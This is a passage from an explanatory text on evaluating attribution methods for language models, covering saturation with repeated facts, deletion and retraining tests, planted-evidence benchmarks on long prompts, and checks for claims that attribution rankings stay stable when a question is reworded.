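*XU-RS* (2026) includes a useful check for this problem. It explains a Llama model's answers to multiple-choice questions using baselines from three collections of reference texts, then repeats the calculation with each collection left out. The resulting rankings of the prompt's sections must have a median rank correlation of at least 0.90, and the highest-scored option must match in at least 80% of questions. The paper notes that these criteria measure whether the calculations agree, not whether the scores identify meaningful evidence.

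When a prompt repeats a fact, the gradient can be zero for every statement of it, even if the answer depends on that fact. Suppose a prompt states twice that Ray does not flip the coin. Let *a* and *b* stand for the two statements, with a value of 1 for present and 0 for absent. If either statement is enough, the output could be *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is 1 when at least one of them is present. The slope is 1 − *b* with respect to *a* and 1 − *a* with respect to *b*, so both slopes are zero when both statements are present.

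The table compares this case with one where the model needs two different facts, so that the output is *ab*.

| | Either statement is enough | Both statements are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, each | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output after erasing one | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, each | ½ | ½ |
| Fall in output after erasing both | 1 | 1 |

When the model needs only one of two copies of a statement, gradient × input gives both a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. When the model needs two different statements, the scores add up to 2, twice the actual fall. Integrated gradients always adds up to the right total, but it gives the same scores in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a spare copy from an essential fact. Erasing one statement and then both distinguishes the two cases.

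This is a form of saturation, because one copy has already raised the output as far as it can go. In real models the scores are rarely exactly zero, but they can still be very small.

A rewording can change attribution scores by removing a repetition. If the original states a fact twice and the rewording states it once, the remaining statement's score can rise from 0 to 1 even though the answer still depends on the same fact. A reasoning trace can also create redundancy. Once the trace has restated that only Dayton flipped the coin, the question's own statement may be redundant, which is one way the trace can draw attribution away from the question.

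### Deletion tests and unfamiliar text

A deletion test is meant to check whether scores are faithful, but the shortened text can be unlike anything in the model's training data. Deleting the four words "Ray", "not", "flip" and "coin" from the question leaves "does the". The probability of "no" may then fall because the evidence is gone or because the model predicts poorly from such a fragment. A method could do well in the test by ranking highly the words whose removal makes the text ungrammatical.

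One remedy is to remove tokens at random, keeping those with higher attribution scores more often. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and has it replaced with zeros otherwise. Researchers then measure how much closer the model's output is to the original than when the whole input is zeros. This avoids a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant tokens, but Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that it rates methods higher when they keep more text.

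The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. A higher result is supposed to mean a more faithful method.

| Source of scores | Average number of words kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 |

Random numbers beat both established methods only because they kept four times as many words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 keep an average of 0.88 of four words. Taking their square roots, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, raises the average to 1.6 words without changing the ranking. After the correction, random numbers came last on the film reviews for both models in the study.

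The gradient methods did better in the reverse test, which removes high-scoring words and measures how much the output changes. On one of the two models, random numbers and integrated gradients both averaged 0.499 over five datasets, while gradient × input averaged 0.493 and plain gradients 0.490. On the other model, all three methods did clearly better than random. Huang and Chan acknowledge that even this softer kind of removal produces embeddings unlike those of natural text.

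Bau Lab describes a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-scored features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left, so that the model is not tested on unfamiliar inputs. In a 2019 study, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of features. However, the new model may learn to use features that the old one ignored, so ROAR gives only indirect evidence about the old one.

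Shilpika and colleagues replace the token instead of deleting it. They average over all the tokens that could stand in its place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one in that context. The score is

log [*P*(response | prompt) / *P*(response | prompt with the token unknown)].

Suppose the model assigns "not" a probability of 0.6 in "Ray does … flip the coin", and the answer "no" has a probability of 0.9 with "not" and 0.1 with any other word. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the score is log(0.9/0.58) = 0.44. Weighting words by their probability keeps most of the text plausible, but it gives predictable words low scores. If "not" had a probability of 0.99, its score would fall to about 0.01, even though replacing it would still reverse the answer.

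### Planted evidence in long prompts

Benchmarks with planted evidence test a ranking without relying on how the model reacts to damaged text. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated passage, asked for the password, and checked that the model answered correctly. The model could not have known the password from its training, so it must have used the planted sentence.

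The measure is the share of total attribution that falls on the planted sentence, the question and the opening instructions. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. AT2 uses a linear model to predict influence. ABO, the paper's own method, searches for the extra attention to each token that makes the answer most probable. The two columns on the right give the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one, calculated from the published shares.

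| Method | Share, 1,000 tokens | Share, 10,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse on long prompts, but the shares fall steeply mainly because the same 72 or so relevant tokens are mixed with ten times as much other text. The ratios did not fall for any method on this model. On Llama-2-7B, the ratio for gradient × input fell from 1.7 at 1,000 tokens to 0.9 at 4,000, where irrelevant tokens scored slightly higher on average than relevant ones.

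More seriously, gradient scores were weak even on the shorter prompts, where a relevant token had only 1.5 times the gradient norm of an irrelevant one. In the paper's heat map of AT2's scores, much of the misplaced attribution is on punctuation and common words such as "the".

Some of that attribution may not be an error. A gradient norm measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and changing irrelevant text could still disturb the model's attention even though the text contributes nothing to the password. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a related case in which one sensor records temperature plus electrical noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it depends on the second sensor even though that sensor alone carries no information about temperature. A word that human labellers consider irrelevant could have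 a similar role.

Gradient scores did much better in a test that used only their ranking. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the rest. With 90% of the tokens gone, accuracy was 41.0% using the gradient norm and 41.2% using gradient × input, compared with 3.6% using equal scores. ABO reached 65.1%. A gradient ranking can therefore be good enough to shorten a document even when its score for any one word is not very informative.

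These benchmarks involve finding information in a text, and Zhang and colleagues name multi-step reasoning as future work. The coin prompts in the 2023 study were also much shorter than the benchmarks' prompts. A planted-evidence test for that study would need word problems whose necessary facts are known in advance and stay the same in every rewording.

### Checks for a claim about robustness

Bau Lab advises researchers to compare several attribution methods, repeat the calculation on a model with random weights, and confirm the results by intervening on the input. All three checks need some adaptation before they can support a claim about rewording.

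Researchers should include at least one method that does not use gradients, such as erasure, and use every method to explain the same quantity, such as the lead of "no" over "yes". If the gradient ranking stays the same across wordings but the erasure ranking changes, they should claim only that the gradient ranking is stable. If both rankings stay the same, the evidence would be stronger, but both methods could still miss a fact that is stated more than once, so researchers should also erase repeated statements together.

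A model with random weights can show how much of the stability comes from the text and the architecture alone. Suppose the rank correlation between the scores for two wordings is 0.80 in the trained model. If it is 0.78 in the random model, almost none of the stability depends on what the model learned, but if it is 0.20, training has contributed to the stability. Scores that are only random noise would fail this version of the test, because their rankings would be unstable in the trained model too.

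This control matters most when comparing standard with chain-of-thought prompting, because the unchanged reasoning in the worked examples could keep the scores stable even in a scrambled model. Researchers should therefore run the scrambled model with both prompts and check whether the difference in stability between the prompts is larger in the trained model.

An intervention has to change the tokens that the attribution ranks highest, and the model should write a new trace each time. If "not" ranks first in both wordings, replacing it with "also" should change the answer far more often in each wording than replacing a low-ranked word. The replacement should leave a natural sentence, and the correct answer to the new question should be known. This tests the word's total effect, which a gradient at the answer does not measure.

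Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on 50 GSM8K problems that a distilled DeepSeek model had answered wrongly after misreading or overlooking a word. In one, 20% of 20 students take contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz, but the model calculated 25% of all 20. When the researchers increased the model's attention to "remaining", it calculated 25% of 16 and reached the right answer. The same kind of intervention corrected the answers to 45 of the 50 problems.

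The researchers chose these words by hand, so the result supports their interpretation of the errors rather than any attribution method. To test a method, one would use its scores to choose which word to boost, then compare the number of corrected answers with the number after boosting a random word. This comparison is needed because some wrong answers might change after any disturbance that makes the model write a new trace.
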